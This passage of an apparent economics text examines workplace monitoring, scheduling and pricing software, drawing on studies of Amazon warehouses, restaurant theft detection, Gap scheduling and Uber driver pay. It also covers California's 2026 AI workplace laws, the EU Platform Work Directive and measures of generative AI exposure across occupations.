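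## Monitoring, work pace and scheduling software

Call-centre recordings make the work easy to study and also let supervisors time and score each agent. Many warehouses, shops and restaurants now collect similar data. The OECD's survey of managers found such software widespread in the United States and Europe. Most managers thought the tools improved their decisions, but many worried about unclear accountability or harm to workers' health.

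### How the software works

Warehouse workers scan each item they pick for an order. *Pain Points* (Gutelius and Pinto, 2023) describes three measures that Amazon takes from those scans. The "rate" is the number of items or tasks the company expects in an hour, "takt time" is the average number of seconds between scans, and "idle time" is time on the clock without scanning. A worker who scans an item every 36 seconds handles 100 an hour, so meeting a rate of 120 would mean cutting the time per item to 30 seconds.

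Factories have timed workers to set quotas since the early 1900s. Scanners now time every worker all day, so an employer can set the target from the whole workforce's data and rank workers against one another. If the software warns the slowest tenth, some workers will always get a warning, however fast the group becomes. If the employer raises the target once most people reach it, as the American call-centre managers described, working harder this month leads to a higher target next month.

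Some systems also start the disciplinary process. In a 2018 letter to the US labour board, a lawyer for Amazon wrote that the company's system "automatically generates any warnings or terminations" over quality or productivity (quoted in SmarterArticles, *No Robo Bosses Act*, 2026). Amazon denied that it fires people automatically and said supervisors can override the system. An Amazon warehouse worker wrote in Fortune (2024) that anyone who misses the required work rate risks a written warning and dismissal.

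Scheduling software uses sales forecasts to predict how busy a shop will be in each part of the day, then calculates how many staff are needed and assigns the shifts. When the forecast changes, the manager can add or cancel shifts at short notice.

### More output for the same pay

If a picker earns $20 an hour and the target rises from 100 to 120 items an hour, the labour cost per item falls from 20 cents to 16.7 cents, which saves the employer $4 for every hour worked at the new pace. This gain comes from the picker working harder, whereas with an assistant program most of the gain comes from the software. If the wage stays at $20, the picker is worse off.

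Scheduling software cuts the time employers pay for when there is little to do. For example, a shop open for ten hours might need six staff during four busy hours and three the rest of the time. Keeping six people there all day takes 60 paid hours, while matching staff to the forecast takes 42. At the median shop wage of $17.03, the owner saves about $307 a day, and sales per paid hour rise by 43% if customers buy as much as before. Nobody's hourly wage falls, but the staff lose 18 hours of pay between them. Shops near new Amazon warehouses similarly cut hours and left hourly rates almost unchanged.

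Monitoring can also lower the wage an employer needs to offer. In a model that the economists Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz published in 1984, employers who can't watch their staff closely pay more than other jobs do, so that workers have something to lose if a manager catches them slacking. In simplified form,

smallest loss that deters slacking = value of slacking to the worker ÷ chance of being caught

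If slacking is worth $100 to a worker and the chance of being caught is 5%, losing the job must cost the worker at least $2,000 to deter this. If scanners raise the chance to 50%, a loss of $200 is enough. The employer can then remove the $1,800 difference in the worker's rent without automating any of the worker's tasks. Employers may still pay above the going rate to keep people from leaving, and there is little direct evidence that scanners have lowered wages in this way.

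Monitoring can raise pay too. Workers on commission or tips earn more if it helps them sell more, and managers with better records can give extra hours to reliable staff. Monitoring can also support training, as at the European financial company where coaches used software that analysed every call. It could improve safety if employers used the data to spot workers who need rest.

### Restaurants that started watching for theft

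*Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013) studied 392 restaurants in five mid-priced American chains between 2010 and 2012. The restaurants installed Restaurant Guard, a program that checks sales records for signs of theft. For example, a waiter might take cash for a drink, move the drink to another table's bill and keep the money. The program flagged only blatant cases and sent managers a weekly report on each server.

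The restaurants got the program at different times, depending on the schedule of the installation team at NCR, the vendor. The economists could therefore use difference-in-differences, comparing changes at restaurants that already had the program with changes at those still waiting. NCR also ran the program on older records, so the economists could identify thefts that managers had never seen.

| Measure, per restaurant | Average during the study | Change with monitoring |
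|---|---|---|
| Flagged theft in a week | $108 | −22% |
| Revenue in a week | $43,697 | +$2,975 (about 7%) |
| Drink sales in a week | $8,879 | +$927 (10.5%) |
| Tips as a share of card sales | 14.8% | +0.3 percentage points |

The rise in revenue was more than 100 times the fall in flagged theft. Either the program stopped a lot of theft that it couldn't flag, or waiters who could no longer steal worked harder for tips. Pierce and colleagues find some support for the second explanation. The same employees sold about $2 more an hour after the program was installed, and customers tipped a larger share of the bill.

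Managers rarely dismissed people the program had flagged, because training replacements takes time and they would have had to replace much of their staff. Employees with a record of theft were more likely to leave, apparently by choice. Other servers worked 2.25 more hours a week, a large increase given that the average employee worked 22.

The figures allow a rough estimate of how restaurants and staff shared the gain. If cash tips changed in line with card tips, total tips rose by about $580 a week per restaurant. The economists calculate that owners made at least $556 a week in profit from the extra drink sales alone, and owners would also have earned something on extra food. But if much of the new revenue was money that staff had previously been stealing, they may have lost much of what they gained in tips. The 2015 version of *Cleaning House*, published in *Management Science*, describes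 the gain in legitimate tips as substantial.

The restaurant results cover only the first few months, and the effect on revenue shrank over that time. They also depend on how restaurants pay their staff. American waiters earn a low fixed wage plus tips, so selling more raises their income immediately. An hourly warehouse worker who picks more items earns nothing extra unless the employer adds a reward for it.

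### Steadier shifts at Gap

In 2015 and 2016, researchers including Joan Williams, Susan Lambert and Saravanan Kesavan tested whether stores at the clothing chain Gap lose money when they give staff more predictable hours. They randomly chose which of 28 stores in San Francisco and Chicago would change their scheduling. The chosen stores made shifts more regular, let staff swap them through an app, offered some part-timers a minimum number of hours and added staff at busy times.

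Compared with the other stores, sales were about 3% higher and total hours nearly 2% lower, so sales per hour worked rose by about 5%. Schedules that follow the forecast closely may reduce a shop's sales, for instance if experienced staff leave or nobody is free to help a customer. The stores changed hours but not wage rates, so staff gained mainly in predictability. The experiment covered one chain in two cities, and some of the extra sales may have come from nearby competitors.

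### Robots and injuries at Amazon

Employers often promote warehouse robots as a safety measure because the robots take over heavy lifting and long walks. Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, compared Amazon warehouses with and without robots. According to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*, the sample covered more than 140 warehouses between 2016 and 2020.

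Robots were associated with 40% fewer severe injuries, such as broken bones, which kept people off work. They were also associated with 77% more non-severe injuries, such as sprains and repetitive strain, which often led to lighter duties but no missed work. These changes mean more injuries overall unless severe injuries originally made up at least about two thirds of the total.

Burtch and colleagues attribute at least part of the rise in non-severe injuries to a faster pace of work. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* reports that these injuries rose most during busy periods such as Prime Day (Amazon's annual sale) and the winter holidays. The researchers also analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. Those at robotic sites found the work less exhausting but more repetitive. Some reported pick rates two to three times as high as at other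 sites, and some described burnout.

The same robots can therefore make a job physically easier and let employers demand a pace that injures people. Employers decide how much of the time saved goes into a higher target. Because Amazon chose where to install the robots, the study can't separate their effects from those of other differences between warehouses. Injury counts also depend on what workers report and the company records.

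An earlier investigation by the news organisation Reveal seems to contradict the finding on severe injuries. Reveal found that serious injuries were over 50% more common at Amazon's robotic warehouses from 2016 to 2019, according to Marketplace's *Amazon automation could be making some warehouse jobs more dangerous* (2020). The difference may come from the definition of "serious". US safety campaigners and officials often count an injury as serious if the worker misses work or moves to lighter duties, which would include many injuries that Burtch and colleagues call non-severe. The two results would match if Reveal used this definition and severe injuries were just under a quarter of the total at ordinary warehouses.

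### What workers report and Amazon's objection

Gutelius and Pinto, of the University of Illinois Chicago, surveyed 1,484 Amazon warehouse workers at 451 sites between April and August 2023. About 41% said they had been injured while working at Amazon. In the month before the survey, 69% had taken unpaid time off because of pain or exhaustion from the job, and 34% had done so three or more times. At the average warehouse wage of about $19.64 an hour, three unpaid eight-hour shifts would cost a worker about $471, or about 14% of a month's full-time pay. Some of these workers may have missed only part of a shift and so lost less.

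Workers who felt more pressure to work faster reported more burnout and injuries:

| How often workers feel pressure to work faster | Burned out | Injured at Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Always or most of the time | 78% | 53% |
| Sometimes | 45% | 38% |
| Rarely | 23% | 28% |
| Never | 15% | 26% |

This pattern fits the idea that pace causes injuries, but an injury can also make an unchanged target feel faster. About 45% of workers thought Amazon used monitoring mainly to control or discipline them, while 36% thought it mainly helped them develop their skills.

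The researchers recruited respondents through Facebook ads aimed at people who listed Amazon as their employer or lived near its sites. An Amazon spokesperson called the report "a survey done on social media, by groups with an ulterior motive" (Day, 2023, *Half of Amazon's warehouse workers are injured after just 3 years*). The report's funders included Oxfam America and the National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for workers. The spokesperson recommended the injury data Amazon files with the federal safety regulator, which the company said put it slightly above average in some areas and slightly below in others.

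The objection to recruitment is reasonable, because people in pain have more reason to answer questions about their health. Gutelius and Pinto adjusted the sample to match Amazon's workforce by sex, race and ethnicity, but they couldn't adjust for this difference in willingness to respond. Still, recruitment is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Among workers with a year or less at the company, 31.6% reported an injury, while Amazon's official rate for 2022 was 6.7 per 100 workers. If both figures measured the same thing, injured workers would have to be more than six times as likely as others to complete the survey for recruitment alone to explain the gap.

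The survey counted injuries that the official rules might exclude, so the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. About a third of the injured workers said they had told nobody, and a quarter of that group feared negative consequences. The true figure is probably higher than Amazon's official one and lower than the survey's.

Official data also support some concern. Amazon's injury rate was 6.7 per 100 workers, compared with 5.5 across US warehousing and 2.7 across all industries. The Senate HELP Committee, which oversees health and labour, put Amazon's serious injuries at 6.6 per 100, more than double the rate at other warehouses. Washington State's safety regulator claimed in 2021 that Amazon's monitoring and discipline directly contributed to muscle and joint injuries. Amazon called regulators' allegations inaccurate and contested the state's case.

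### Amazon and Walmart compared

Most research on warehouse monitoring concerns Amazon, so it is hard to tell whether the problems come from online shopping or from Amazon's own methods. *At the Mercy of the Market?* (Kowalski, Pinto and colleagues, 2025) compares warehouses that ship to people's homes with those that supply shops or other businesses. It uses a survey of 401 US warehouse workers, the Chicago survey of Amazon staff, and a similar survey of 444 Walmart warehouse workers. Gutelius and Pinto co-wrote the study, so it isn't an independent check on their earlier work.

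Across the industry, workers who filled home orders faced heavier demands, less safe conditions and lower well-being. Amazon's home-order warehouses were also less fair and had more severe injuries than its other sites. At Walmart the differences were small or absent, although conditions were often poor at both kinds of site. Kowalski and colleagues suggest that Amazon's promise of fast delivery explains the contrast, since Walmart competes more on price.

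The Walmart result is less certain. Only about 58 of Walmart's respondents (13%) worked in home-order warehouses, so the survey could easily miss a moderate difference. The comparison also can't separate the effect of fast delivery from other differences between the two employers.

The pay result matters most for who receives the gain. Across the industry, workers at home-order warehouses did not earn significantly more, despite harder jobs, though a survey of 401 people could miss a small premium. In a competitive labour market, employers would have to pay extra for a faster and riskier job, or workers would go elsewhere. The lack of a clear premium suggests that many workers can't easily leave, which gives employers monopsony power. Amazon employs an estimated 29% of US warehouse workers, so in some places there may be few other warehouses to move to.

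Gutelius and Pinto also note that warehouse wages, after inflation, were lower in 2023 than in 1990, although employment in the industry had soared. Amazon's head of robotics told Fortune (2019) that the efficiencies let the company pass on lower costs to customers. That would fit with flat wages, but the company could also keep part of the saving as profit, and the surveys have no data on prices or profits.

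### California's laws of September 2026

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed four laws on AI at work on 30 September 2026. One restricts AI surveillance that infers emotions or collects data from workers' nervous systems, and another generally bans technological surveillance in workplace bathrooms. The other two concern dismissals and layoffs.

California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, covers automated decision systems, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) describes as typically predictive AI systems that produce scores, classifications or recommendations. From 1 July 2027, employers may not rely solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on it primarily, a person must corroborate the decision with other information. Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026) gives managers'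 evaluations, peer reviews and personnel files as examples of such information.

The employer must also notify the worker in writing and name someone who can explain the decision. According to CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), workers can ask for a description of the data about them that the system used, and the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, about three days' pay at the average warehouse wage. Unions can waive the law's protections in a contract.

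The law regulates dismissals but does not change the rate or the timing of each scan. SmarterArticles argues that human review means little if the reviewer only checks the system's result against the same system's numbers. Requiring other information should help, but a manager's evaluation may also be based on the worker's scan rate. Workers will at least have a written account to challenge, which could make careless dismissals riskier for employers.

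SB 951 adds to an existing duty to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs. Reed Smith, a law firm, says the duty applies to employers with at least 75 staff who lay off 50 or more within 30 days, or who close or move a site. Under the new law, if AI or other automation is wholly or substantially the cause, the notice must include details such as which job functions the employer will automate. According to CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026), the state must also publish summaries of the notices and, by January 2028, report on AI's effects on hiring.

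Unions sponsored both laws. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the California Chamber of Commerce opposed them because of compliance costs and potential penalties. Those costs would be highest for employers that use software to discipline many people, since a person must now review each case. Newsom had partly shared the objection a year earlier. Cardman's *California Passes a Bunch of New Employment Laws* (2025) reports that he vetoed a broader bill, which also covered wages, hiring and promotion, for imposing "unfocused notification requirements" even on harmless tools. The 2026 law covers only discipline and dismissal, so employers can still use software to set targets and shifts. The European Union has separate rules for people who work through platforms such as ride-hailing apps, where software often sets pay as well.

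SB 951 will also not cover many of the jobs that disappear. The call centre in the earlier example could lay off its 13 surplus agents without giving notice, or not replace people who leave. An earlier draft required employers to tell the state when they stopped hiring because of AI, but the legislature dropped that requirement before passing the law.

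## Trip records from ride-hailing apps: pay set by algorithm

Unlike warehouse or scheduling software, ride-hailing apps also set the price of every job. Their records show unusually directly how the money is divided. For each trip, the passenger pays one amount, the driver receives another, and the platform keeps the difference. A driver's trip history can include both amounts for thousands of trips, but it leaves out the platform's costs and what the driver spends on fuel and the car.

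### From a fixed share to two separate prices

Uber originally priced a trip by time and distance and kept a fixed percentage of the fare. In Britain this take rate was 20% and later 25%, so a driver on the higher rate received £15 of a £20 fare. If Uber charged passengers more, the driver's pay rose in proportion.

The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022) reports that Uber began that year to replace US pay based on time and distance alone with pay set by an algorithm using "several factors". Uber made the same change in London in February 2023 and in the rest of the UK by that summer. The passenger's price and the driver's pay now vary independently. In effect, the platform predicts what a passenger will pay and what a driver will accept, and keeps the difference. The known inputs include the place, the time and the chance that either side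 cancels, but Uber does not publish the formulas. Drivers see their own pay before they accept a trip, but not the passenger's price.

### British trips before and after the change

Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, obtained trip records through data protection law, which entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds on them. With Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, they collected the Uber records of 258 British drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

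A driver's hourly pay depends on which hours count as work. A British employment tribunal counted all the time a driver is logged in and available, including waiting, and the UK Supreme Court upheld that view in 2021. Uber counts and pays for only the time spent driving to a pickup or carrying a passenger. The figures below are before drivers' costs and adjusted for inflation. The middle row can be calculated from the other two.

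| | Year before dynamic pricing | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour, Uber's definition | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Share of logged-in time that Uber counts | 60% | 53% |
| Pay per hour, tribunal's definition | £22.20 | £19.06 |

Pay fell by 14% on the tribunal's definition but only 3% on Uber's. If drivers had stayed busy for 60% of their time, they would have earned about £21.50 an hour after the change. Longer waits therefore account for roughly £2.50 of the £3.14 loss, and lower pay for the work itself accounts for the rest.

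Uber's median take rate rose from 25% to 29%, and on some trips it was above 50%. A £20 fare divides as follows:

| Take rate | Driver | Uber |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, the fixed rate before | £15.00 | £5.00 |
| 29%, the median after | £14.20 | £5.80 |
| 50%, some trips after | £10.00 | £10.00 |

A driver can earn more from a smaller share of a higher fare, so the take rate alone doesn't show whether the driver earned less. At 71% of a £22 fare, the driver would get £15.62.

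The mean take rate stayed at 25% because Uber kept less than before on some trips, and on some it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. When the press reported cuts as high as 47%, Uber replied that such rates did not hold over a whole week and that its share had been stable for years. The mean supports that reply. But Uber took its largest percentages from the most expensive trips, and an average that counts every trip equally does not show this. If Uber kept 15% of a £10 fare and 35% of a £30 fare, its average take rate would be 25%, but it would keep £12 of the £40 that passengers paid, or 30%.

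Binns and colleagues also calculate what Uber keeps for each hour a driver is busy, before its own costs. This rose by 38%, from £8.47 in the two years to February 2022 to £11.70 after dynamic pricing began. The records show a commission of 20% until 2021 and 25% afterwards, so part of the rise came from the older pricing system, not from dynamic pricing. British prices also rose by about a fifth between the two periods, which would explain much of the remainder if the figures are not adjusted for inflation.

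### Winners, losers and volunteers

Average pay can shift because different people are driving, so the study also followed 114 drivers who worked throughout the year before and the year after the change. Their average pay fell from £18.52 to £17.07 an hour; 93 earned less and 21 earned more. Binns and colleagues describe this as a larger fall than in the full sample, but the drop of £1.45 is less than half the full sample's £3.14. The two comparisons may treat inflation differently.

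Drivers complained that they could no longer guess what a trip would pay. To test this, the researchers trained a statistical model on one year's trips, using more than 60 details of each, and used it to predict pay the following year. A model trained on 2021 trips predicted 2022 pay well. One trained on 2022 did far worse on 2023 than guessing the average, while one trained on 2023 predicted 2024 well. This pattern fits a sudden change in the pay formula, which drivers could learn again over time. The test gives erratic results, though, since a model trained on 2017 also predicted 2023 fairly well.

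The sample is only 258 of Uber's 100,000 or so UK drivers. They volunteered through an organisation that campaigns for drivers, so they may have had more trouble with Uber than most. The records also lack usable take rates for the year just before dynamic pricing, so the 25% "before" figure dates from early 2022 at the latest.

The study also has no comparison group, because the pricing change reached the whole country within months. Passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers were changing too. The researchers say they can attribute the wider spread of take rates to dynamic pricing, but not the fall in pay or the longer waits. Drivers in their workshops blamed a recruitment drive, and one spoke of 10,000 new drivers.

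### American take rates

The best-known American estimates come from Len Sherman of Columbia Business School. *Unpacking Uber & Lyft's Predatory 'Take Rates'* (Ocampo, 2025), a fact sheet from the National Employment Law Project, reports his finding that Uber's take rate rose from about 32% when upfront pricing began to 42% by the end of 2024.

A newer analysis by Sherman covers nine years of records, about 50,000 trips, from three drivers in Dallas, Miami and Tampa. Jalopnik's *Uber's Rising Rideshare Fares Aren't Helping Its Drivers With Inflation* reports that each driver had worked in one city for at least five years, mostly on Uber's standard services. Fares rose while the drivers' pay hardly changed. Business Insider's *Uber's Take Rate Surpasses 50%, Affecting Driver Income* (2026) reports that Uber's share, at most 20% a decade ago, passed 50% this year in some cities. Because the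 analysis follows the same people, a change in the kind of driver is less likely to explain the trend, but three drivers cannot represent a whole country.

Uber says that it kept 21% of the average fare in the third quarter of 2025. Much of the distance between 21% and 50% comes from what each side counts. Ocampo reproduces an Uber pay statement that gives the driver 45% of passengers' payments and Uber 17%. The other 38% went on what Uber calls taxes and operating expenses. Out of $100 in fares, that is:

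| Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|
| Driver | $45 |
| Uber, by its own definition | $17 |
| Taxes and Uber's operating expenses | $38 |

The take rate is 17% if the $38 is left out of Uber's share and 55% if it is included. The higher figure measures how much of a passenger's money does not reach the driver, but it overstates what Uber's owners gain, since some of the $38 goes to governments and insurers. Ocampo objects that Uber deducts its own expenses before calculating its share, while drivers pay for fuel, repairs and the car out of their $45.

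Gridwise, whose app tracks drivers' earnings, has a larger sample. *The 2026 Annual Gig Mobility Report* (Gridwise, 2026) found that passengers paid nearly 10% more in 2025 and platform fees per trip rose by over 33%, while drivers' gross hourly pay rose by 4.1%. *Inside the Q2 2026 Rideshare Economy* (Gridwise, 2026) put Uber's average fee in spring 2026 at $5.30 a trip and its median price at $18.01. These figures suggest that the fee was about 29% of the price, though dividing an average by a median gives only a rough estimate. Gridwise lists cheaper insurance among the likely reasons for the higher fee, so the fee is probably what remains after insurance. Drivers' pay per trip also reached a record that spring. American drivers' pay was therefore not falling everywhere, but platform fees were growing much faster.

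### Why higher fares raised hourly pay only briefly

A bigger share of the fare might not help drivers for long. *Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate* (Hall, Horton and Knoepfle, 2023) studied 36 US cities from June 2014 to January 2017, when Uber still paid drivers a fixed share. Uber changed its standard fares at different times in different cities, so the economists could compare each city with others in the same week. Hall and Knoepfle were Uber employees and shareholders, and Horton's spouse had been one, though their contract gave nobody the right to review the paper before publication.

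In the first week after a 10% fare rise, drivers' hourly earnings rose by about 6%. Within eight weeks the gain had almost disappeared. A driver's hourly earnings are roughly

standard fare × surge multiplier × share of time with a passenger

where the surge multiplier is the extra that Uber charges when cars are scarce. A 10% rise in the standard fare lowered the average multiplier by about 2% and the share of time with a passenger by about 7%. Multiplying 1.10 by 0.98 and 0.93 gives 1.003, an increase of 0.3%. The economists' direct estimate is 0.7%, and it could be zero.

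Drivers waited longer between trips because better pay per trip led them to work more hours, while higher prices deterred some passengers. Total time with passengers fell by about 2.5%. The remaining passengers waited about 6% less for a car, but Hall and colleagues think this did not make up for the higher price. Drivers as a group were probably a little better off, since they chose to work more.

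The result depends on easy entry. Anyone with a suitable car could log in, and Uber had little reason to turn drivers away because it paid nothing for waiting time and having idle drivers nearby improved the service.

The British figures partly fit this account, since longer waits caused most of the loss. But by the same logic, lower pay should have driven people off the app until those who stayed were busier, and instead waits stayed long. Uber may have recruited many drivers that year, as the workshop participants believed, or drivers' other options may have worsened. Higher passenger prices may also have reduced the number of trips. Each of these could lower hourly pay even if the algorithm divided every fare as before.

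### Pay floors and waiting time

When a city raises the minimum pay per trip, more drivers log in, each gets fewer trips, and hourly pay falls back towards its old level. A rule can raise hourly pay permanently only if it makes the platform pay drivers for waiting time or limits the number of drivers.

New York City did both. In 2018 it stopped issuing most new licences for ride-hailing vehicles, and since 2019 it has set a minimum payment for each trip based on time and distance. The formula divides those rates by the share of time that drivers spend with passengers. In simplified form,

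minimum pay per hour with a passenger = target hourly pay ÷ share of time with a passenger

If the target is $30 an hour and drivers carry passengers 60% of the time, the minimum is $50 per passenger hour, or about $16.70 for a 20-minute trip. If the share falls to 50%, the minimum rises to $60, or $20 for the same trip, which gives the platforms a reason to keep drivers busy.

Uber and Lyft responded to New York's pay floor by blocking some drivers from logging in at quiet times, as the theory predicts for a platform that has to pay for waiting. The floor protects the hourly pay of drivers who are on the road, but drivers who are locked out lose hours, much as shop workers do under scheduling software. New York is therefore a test of a pay floor combined with limits on entry, and its results are little help in predicting what a floor would do in a city that let anyone drive.

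Seattle also guarantees its drivers minimum pay, and Uber blames such rules for the city's high fares. A drivers' union disputes this in *Taking Seattle for a Ride* (2025), which uses tax data on more than 1.4 million trips. It found that Uber's average cut per trip rose steeply between 2019, when it was $4.69, and 2024. The pay minimum and Uber's larger cut could both have raised fares, since fares have to cover both.

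A bill introduced in Congress in 2025 would cap the take rate at 25% and make platforms disclose it after every trip. How much this would help drivers depends on how platforms complied. If Uber now keeps 42% of a $20 fare, the driver gets $11.60. Uber could comply by raising the driver's pay to $15, but the higher pay would attract new drivers, and their competition would reduce some of the gain. Or it could cut the fare to $15.47 without changing the driver's pay. Most of the benefit would then go to passengers, although drivers might get more trips.

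### Different pay for the same work

When an algorithm sets each payment separately, two drivers can also be paid differently for similar trips. Veena Dubal, an American law professor, uses the term "algorithmic wage discrimination" for paying people different hourly rates for broadly the same work, using formulas that draw on data about each person. The term is broader than discrimination by race or sex, though an algorithm could produce that too if, for example, one group had fewer other job options and accepted lower offers. Dubal also compares such work to gambling, because drivers can't tell what they will earn in the next hour.

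Uber's chief executive told investors in February 2024 that the company was focused on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", based partly on drivers' behaviour. This could mean that Uber learns the lowest pay each driver will accept, or that it sends airport trips to drivers who like them. To find out, researchers would need records of what Uber offered different drivers for the same trip at the same moment, which the British data do not include.

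The evidence in the trip records is mixed. Some drivers' pay held up after dynamic pricing while others' fell, even though the two groups had worked similar hours and had similar experience. The drivers whose pay held up also accepted slightly more of the trips they were offered. The opposite pattern would be more likely if the software offered lower pay to drivers who accepted too readily. But these drivers may have accepted more trips because their offers were better.

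American drivers report similar worries. Groups that campaign for gig workers surveyed more than 2,500 Uber drivers and concluded that algorithmic pay lowers earnings and leaves drivers confused, according to San Francisco Public Press' *Drivers Protest Uber’s Black Box Fare System*. The survey recorded drivers' opinions rather than the pay they were offered.

Personal offers may also be more efficient. Suppose three passengers will each pay $15 for a trip, and the three available drivers would accept no less than $8, $10 and $14 respectively.

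| | Same pay for every driver | Personal offers |
|---|---|---|
| Most profitable choice for the platform | two drivers at $10 | three drivers at $8, $10 and $14 |
| Passengers who get a car | 2 | 3 |
| Platform keeps | $10 | $13 |
| Drivers' pay above their minimum | $2 | $0 |
| Total gain | $12 | $13 |

With a single rate, hiring the third driver would mean paying all three $14, which would leave the platform only $3. With personal offers, the third passenger also gets a ride, which creates an extra dollar of value. The platform takes that dollar and the $2 that used to go to the first driver, and it pays the driver with the fewest alternatives the least.

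The warehouse that chose an $18 machine over an eleventh packer faced the same problem. If it could pay each packer a different wage, it would hire the eleventh. Personalised pay can therefore prevent some wasteful automation, but it also transfers money from workers to owners. Competition limits the transfer, because drivers who can easily switch apps will not accept low offers for long.

Little is known about how far this practice has spread beyond apps. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, write that platforms now use algorithms to assign work and set pay in cleaning, care and translation. Ordinary employers find it harder to pay each worker a different hourly rate, because colleagues compare wages and many contracts fix them. Bonuses are easier to vary. A call centre that adjusted each agent's bonus target based on their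 own record would be personalising pay without changing anyone's official rate.

### The EU's Platform Work Directive

The European Union responded to such systems with *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive. It makes it easier for platform workers to claim employee status, which usually brings a minimum wage and paid leave. It also regulates the software, but it does not set pay rates.

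Courts and authorities must presume that a person is an employee if the facts indicate that the platform directs and controls the work, unless the platform proves otherwise. National law decides what counts as direction and control, under a compromise that Fortune (2024) reported as leaving the most important decisions to member states. The same driver could therefore count as an employee in one country and self-employed in another. For existing contracts, the presumption covers only the period from 2 December 2026. A platform that had to pay employees for waiting would have the same incentive as in New York to limit how many people log in.

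The directive's rules on software also protect the self-employed. Platforms must tell people which automated systems they use, including those that price individual jobs, and what the main factors in the systems' decisions are and how much weight each has. They must also explain how a person's data or behaviour affects the result, so a platform would have to disclose that it lowers offers to drivers who usually accept them. It could still lower them, because the directive does not ban personalised pay. The rules also do not explicitly require platforms to show drivers each passenger's fare.

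Drivers can ask for an explanation of any automated decision, including one about pay. The platform must give written reasons for the more serious decisions, such as refusing payment or closing an account, and must answer a request for review within two weeks. A person must make any decision to suspend or dismiss a driver. This is stricter than California's rule, which lets software play a part in a dismissal if someone corroborates it. Dutch regulators had already fined Uber €825 million under other rules in August 2026 over automated dismissals, according to Simet and Bacciarelli.

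Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). Unions fear that some governments will use the occasion to weaken existing protections (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of the directive. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft by the day before the deadline.

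The European Commission estimates that about 43 million people in the EU work through platforms and that one in five has the wrong employment status. *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that, on the day of the directive's deadline, the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively". The Commission can take governments that miss the deadline to the EU's Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for passing a whistle-blower law late.

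## Wages and jobs since 2022 in occupations that use generative AI

Economists rank occupations by how much of the work generative AI (software that produces text or images on request) could do or already does. They then compare pay and employment in high- and low-ranked jobs before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They use this method because no equivalent of ride-hailing apps' trip-by-trip pay records exists for clerks and call-centre agents who work with generative AI. The results depend heavily on the ranking, and rankings differ widely in where they place clerical jobs.

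### What AI could do and who uses it

The most widely used exposure score comes from a 2024 study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who rated work tasks by whether a system like GPT-4 could at least double a worker's productivity. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) describes how the main version adds the tasks up. In simplified form,

exposure = (tasks AI can do directly + ½ × tasks AI can do with additional software) ÷ all tasks

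If AI could do three of a receptionist's ten tasks directly and four more with additional software, the score is (3 + 2) ÷ 10, or 0.5.

The AI company Anthropic publishes a measure of actual AI use by occupation. The company uses software to sort conversations with its chatbot, Claude, by work task. An occupation's score is the share of its tasks, weighted by importance, that appear in those conversations.

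Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, surveyed about 5,000 American adults in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. They showed each worker the ten most important tasks in that person's occupation, then asked which the person did and which they used AI for. By May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs.

The table compares the three approaches. The first two columns come from Bick and colleagues, who calculated how many workers in each occupation would use AI if use simply followed a more generous version of the exposure score. The Claude scores come from *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026), by Edlich and Slok, economists at the investment firm Apollo.

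| Occupation | Use predicted from exposure | Workers who report using AI | Share of tasks seen in Claude chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service agents | 61% | 30% | 70% |
| Data entry keyers | 56% | 27% | 67% |
| Medical secretaries | 61% | 17% | 36% |
| Receptionists | 54% | 8% | 43% |
| Bank tellers | 52% | 18% | 2% |

Cleaning, cooking and care jobs score low on nearly every measure of AI use or exposure. About 14% of janitors and 11% of fast food workers told Bick and colleagues that they used AI at work, and only 1% of restaurant cooks' and childcare workers' tasks appear in the Claude chats. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) lists nursing aides among the low-paid jobs with little exposure, and office and administrative work among the lower-paid jobs with high exposure. Research on exposed occupations therefore covers many middle-skill office workers but few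 of the lowest-paid workers.

### Why the measures disagree

An exposure score measures what AI is technically able to do. Bick and colleagues suggest that clerical workers use AI less than predicted because they handle confidential data, follow fixed procedures and have little reason or freedom to experiment. The scores also reflect the abilities of GPT-4, and the same method gives noticeably different results with newer models.

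Chat logs have a different problem, because the software that classifies them usually has the conversation but not the user's occupation. It assigns more than 15% of ChatGPT messages to "Edit written materials or documents", although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations that officially include this task. A lawyer revising a contract and an assistant revising a report can both be counted under that task. Some of Anthropic's data also can't be split into work and personal use, so a letter written at home may raise the score of an office job.

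Some tasks also take more messages than others. Suppose 1,000 people use AI to write a sales letter and 1,000 use it to fix a spreadsheet. If the letter takes one message and the spreadsheet takes five, the logs will contain five times as many messages about spreadsheets, though the same number of people use AI for each task.

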